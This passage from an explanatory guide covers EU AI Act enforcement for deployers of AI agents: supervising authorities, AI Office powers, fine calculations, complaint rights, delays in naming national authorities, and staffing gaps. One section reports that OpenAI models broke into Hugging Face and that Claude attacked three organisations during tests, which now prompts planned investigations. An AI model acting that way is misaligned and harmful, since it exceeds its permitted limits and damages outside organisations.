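| Deployer and agent | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|
| An online shop with a refund or recruitment agent | The national market surveillance authority |
| A bank with a loan agent | The national financial supervisor |
| The same bank with a recruitment agent | Probably the general authority, because hiring is not a financial service |
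| A hospital with an agent that forms part of a medical device | Normally the authority for medical devices |
| An EU institution | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| A model developer that uses its own agent product | The AI Office, with some exceptions |

Article 74, quoted in *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024), makes the financial supervisor responsible for high-risk systems that regulated financial institutions use, but only where the use is directly connected with their financial services. A bank that uses two agents may therefore answer to a different authority for each. Where a country has several authorities, one must act as the single point of contact, so a deployer that is unsure which authority is responsible can ask that one.

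### Agents from the company that developed the model

Many agents are provided by the developer of their language model. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office exclusively responsible for supervising these products, and also AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. For model developers' products, the European Commission's *Article 75* page lists exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

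The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If the online shop buys an office agent from the company that trained the agent's model, the AI Office supervises that company and the national authority supervises the shop. If the shop builds its own refund agent on a rented model, only the national authority supervises the agent, because the agent and the model have different providers.

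The same reasoning should apply if the shop becomes a provider by turning the developer's office agent into a recruitment tool. The national authority is then responsible for that tool.

Deployers and developers also report incidents to different bodies. Suppose a shop in Portugal uses a developer's recruitment agent in 2028, and the agent rejects everyone with a foreign forklift licence. The shop reports this to the Portuguese authority. The developer reports it to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is located. If that country is Ireland, the Portuguese authority may learn of the incident only from the shop, so the shop should not rely on the developer's report.

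### What the AI Office can do

The amendment sets out the AI Office's powers over these systems. The Office's officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. The Office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. It can also accept commitments from a company and make them binding. If a company ignores an order, the Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

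The AI Office can't use these powers to fine the developer's customers, but its decisions may still affect them. If it orders the developer to withdraw the agent, the shop could lose its recruitment tool during the Christmas rush. The AI Office must notify the national authority before making such a decision, but Article 75 does not require it to warn customers. An order to preserve data could also keep applicants' details on the developer's servers past the deletion date in the contract. A shop that depends on such an agent needs a second way to process applications and a contract that obliges the developer to tell it about such orders.

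### The maximum fines

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* reproduces the amended Article 99, which sets three maximum fines relevant to deployers:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of the deployer duties in Article 26 or the transparency duties in Article 50
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

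The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises. The amendment extended the lower figure to "small mid-caps", except in fines for banned practices. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), small mid-caps are companies that have outgrown the medium-sized category but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

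| Company | Banned practice | Breach of Article 26 or 50 | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, €2 billion turnover | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |
| Small mid-cap, €140 million turnover | €35 million | €4.2 million | €1.4 million |
| Small, €8 million turnover | €560,000 | €240,000 | €80,000 |

For the large company, 3% of €2 billion is €60 million, which is more than €15 million and is therefore the maximum fine. For the small one, the lower figure applies, so the maximum is 3% of €8 million, or €240,000.

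Because of the exception for banned practices, a growing company's maximum fine can rise sharply. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million can be fined at most €3.5 million for a banned practice. If it hires enough people to become a small mid-cap, the maximum rises to €35 million, even if its turnover stays the same. Penalties must be proportionate, so a fine of 70% of annual turnover is very unlikely, but the lower cap would no longer prevent it.

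A small subsidiary of a larger group may not qualify for the lower limit on fines. The EU's definition of small and medium-sized enterprises generally counts the staff and turnover of linked companies, and EU competition law often treats a whole group as one "undertaking".

Fines for Annex III breaches of Article 26 cannot begin before December 2027. Each member state decides how far authorities may fine public bodies, such as town councils.

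### The missing impact assessment

Article 99 sets no maximum fine for breaches of Article 4 on AI literacy, Article 27 on the fundamental rights impact assessment, or Article 86 on explanations.

A bank that skips the assessment may still face a penalty. Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, and since the amendment it expressly allows those penalties to include administrative fines. But the penalty depends on national law, so the same omission could lead to a heavy fine in one country and a warning in another. If the bank also fails to tell applicants about its loan agent, it breaches Article 26 and risks the 3% fine.

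It is hard to see a good reason for leaving Article 27 off the list. When lawmakers reopened the list in 2026 to add the cooperation and contract rules of Article 25, they could have added Article 27 too. They also allowed the AI Office to fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those not on the list. The gap therefore mainly benefits deployers under national supervision, which include nearly all the banks and public bodies that must do the assessment Article 27 requires.

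### What determines the amount

Authorities must consider all relevant circumstances when they decide whether to fine a company and how much. Article 99(7) lists ten factors, and several depend on what the deployer does after it discovers a problem.

Suppose two shops use the same agent in December 2027, and each finds that the agent has rejected 31 applicants with valid foreign licences. The first shop stops the agent that afternoon, informs the vendor and the authority, and reopens the applications. The second lets the agent run until Christmas, by which time it has rejected 400 such applicants, and the authority learns of this from a trade union. The second shop's breach lasted longer, affected more people and was at least negligent. The shop also saved the cost of reviewing applications, and it neither reported the breach nor helped the applicants. Each of these factors can increase the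 fine.

Authorities must also consider how far the deployer was responsible, given its technical and organisational measures. Logs, staff rotas and training records are useful evidence of those measures. The deployer can also point to a fault in the vendor's product, but that argument is weaker if it never checked the product's results.

The list includes intent and negligence, which matters when an agent adopts a banned practice without being told to. A shop that checked its sales agent's conversations every week should receive a lower fine than one that wanted the agent to lie. If a data protection authority has already fined a shop for the same conduct, the market surveillance authority must also take that fine into account.

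### Who can complain

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* has the full text). The complainant does not have to be personally affected, so a trade union, a competitor or one of the shop's own employees can complain about a recruitment agent, as can a rejected applicant.

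The right is fairly weak because Article 85 sets no deadline and does not entitle anyone to a decision. The authority must only take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. Under the GDPR, a person can go to court if the data protection authority has not reported on the progress of a complaint within three months. An applicant who suspects that an agent misused her data may therefore want to consider complaining to both authorities.

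The AI Act does not give her compensation either. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page shows that lawmakers relied on existing remedies in EU and national law, such as a claim for discrimination.

### Many countries were late to name authorities

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify systems. Another twelve had made partial progress, such as publishing a draft law, and six had named neither. Some have probably caught up since. Poland's lower house, for example, had passed its law six days before the count.

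The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 countries on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. The Commission marked three of the entries, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. But the list left out Finland, whose law had been in force since January, so a country missing from the list may still have an authority.

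Denmark's position, for example, is hard to establish. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the nine, under a law in force since August 2025. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported on 6 August 2026 that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. Both accounts could be right if the Danish law covers only some of the Act's rules.

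A deployer's duties apply even if its country has not yet set up an enforcement authority, because the Act applies directly. Enforcement is unlikely there for now, but an authority that starts work in 2027 may still be able to investigate what a company did in 2026, depending on national time limits. The limit is five years for companies that the AI Office supervises.

The delay also affects the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. All 27 countries have named these bodies, but under the amended Article 77 they must request an AI system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. In a country without one, an equality body has to rely on whatever powers it has under other laws.

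### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The most prominent enforcement action so far concerns model developers. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

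Both cases arose from the companies' own tests in the summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such incidents, given its exemption for research and testing.

The investigations would not cover how customers use the two companies' agents, so a shop that uses Claude to answer complaints has no reason to expect to be questioned. The shop could still be affected indirectly if the Commission restricted the model's availability, which it has had the power to do since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

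These cases provide little evidence of how strictly national authorities will treat deployers. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, and those reports should make this clearer.

### Do authorities have the staff and the tools?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents put considerable strain on the Act's institutions. Dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office makes it less clear who is responsible for an agent and can delay intervention. Supervision also requires technical expertise and large investment, which governments struggle to provide. Authorities check systems only from time to time, so they are poorly equipped to monitor an agent in use and intervene when it does something harmful.

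Published staffing figures support the point about resources, at least at EU level. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In September, the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people, as cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

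National authorities supervise nearly all deployers, while these officials mainly deal with models. AI Founders, a Czech website, concludes from the low number of officials that companies should expect complaints rather than random audits. That may well be true, but the number is poor evidence for it.

The problem for national authorities, by contrast, is that expertise is spread thinly. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) surveys 30 European countries and finds that 67% divide enforcement among existing regulators, while about 27% concentrate it in one main body. Some of its classifications are debatable. For instance, it counts the Netherlands as centralised, although a Dutch draft law from April proposes ten sectoral authorities. Ireland has designated 15 bodies. A financial supervisor's knowledge of lending helps it judge an AI agent's loan decisions, but it is unlikely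 that each of 15 regulators has a team that can analyse how an agent uses its tools.

The criticism of divided powers is strongest when the fault lies in a developer's product. If the Portuguese authority suspects that a developer's recruitment agent discriminates by design, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Another employer using the agent to assess 400 applicants each working day would assess about 34,000 in that time. The Portuguese authority can still act against employers in Portugal immediately, so the delay mainly harms applicants in countries whose authorities have not noticed the problem.

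The 2026 amendment addresses part of this criticism. The AI Office now supervises both the model and the agent when they come from the same company, and national authorities must assist it. It may bring in outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but that money does not pay for routine checks on companies that comply. Supervision remains divided for agents that a vendor or deployer builds on another company's model. If a national authority can't get information about such a model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

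The amendment does little to help authorities monitor agents in use. The new inspection powers suit investigations of suspected breaches, and the deployer still monitors the agent from day to day. Constant official access to every employer's agents would be intrusive, and the authorities would not have enough staff to read the data. They could instead request a week of logs from a few dozen employers each year and check whether anyone had acted on the recorded errors.
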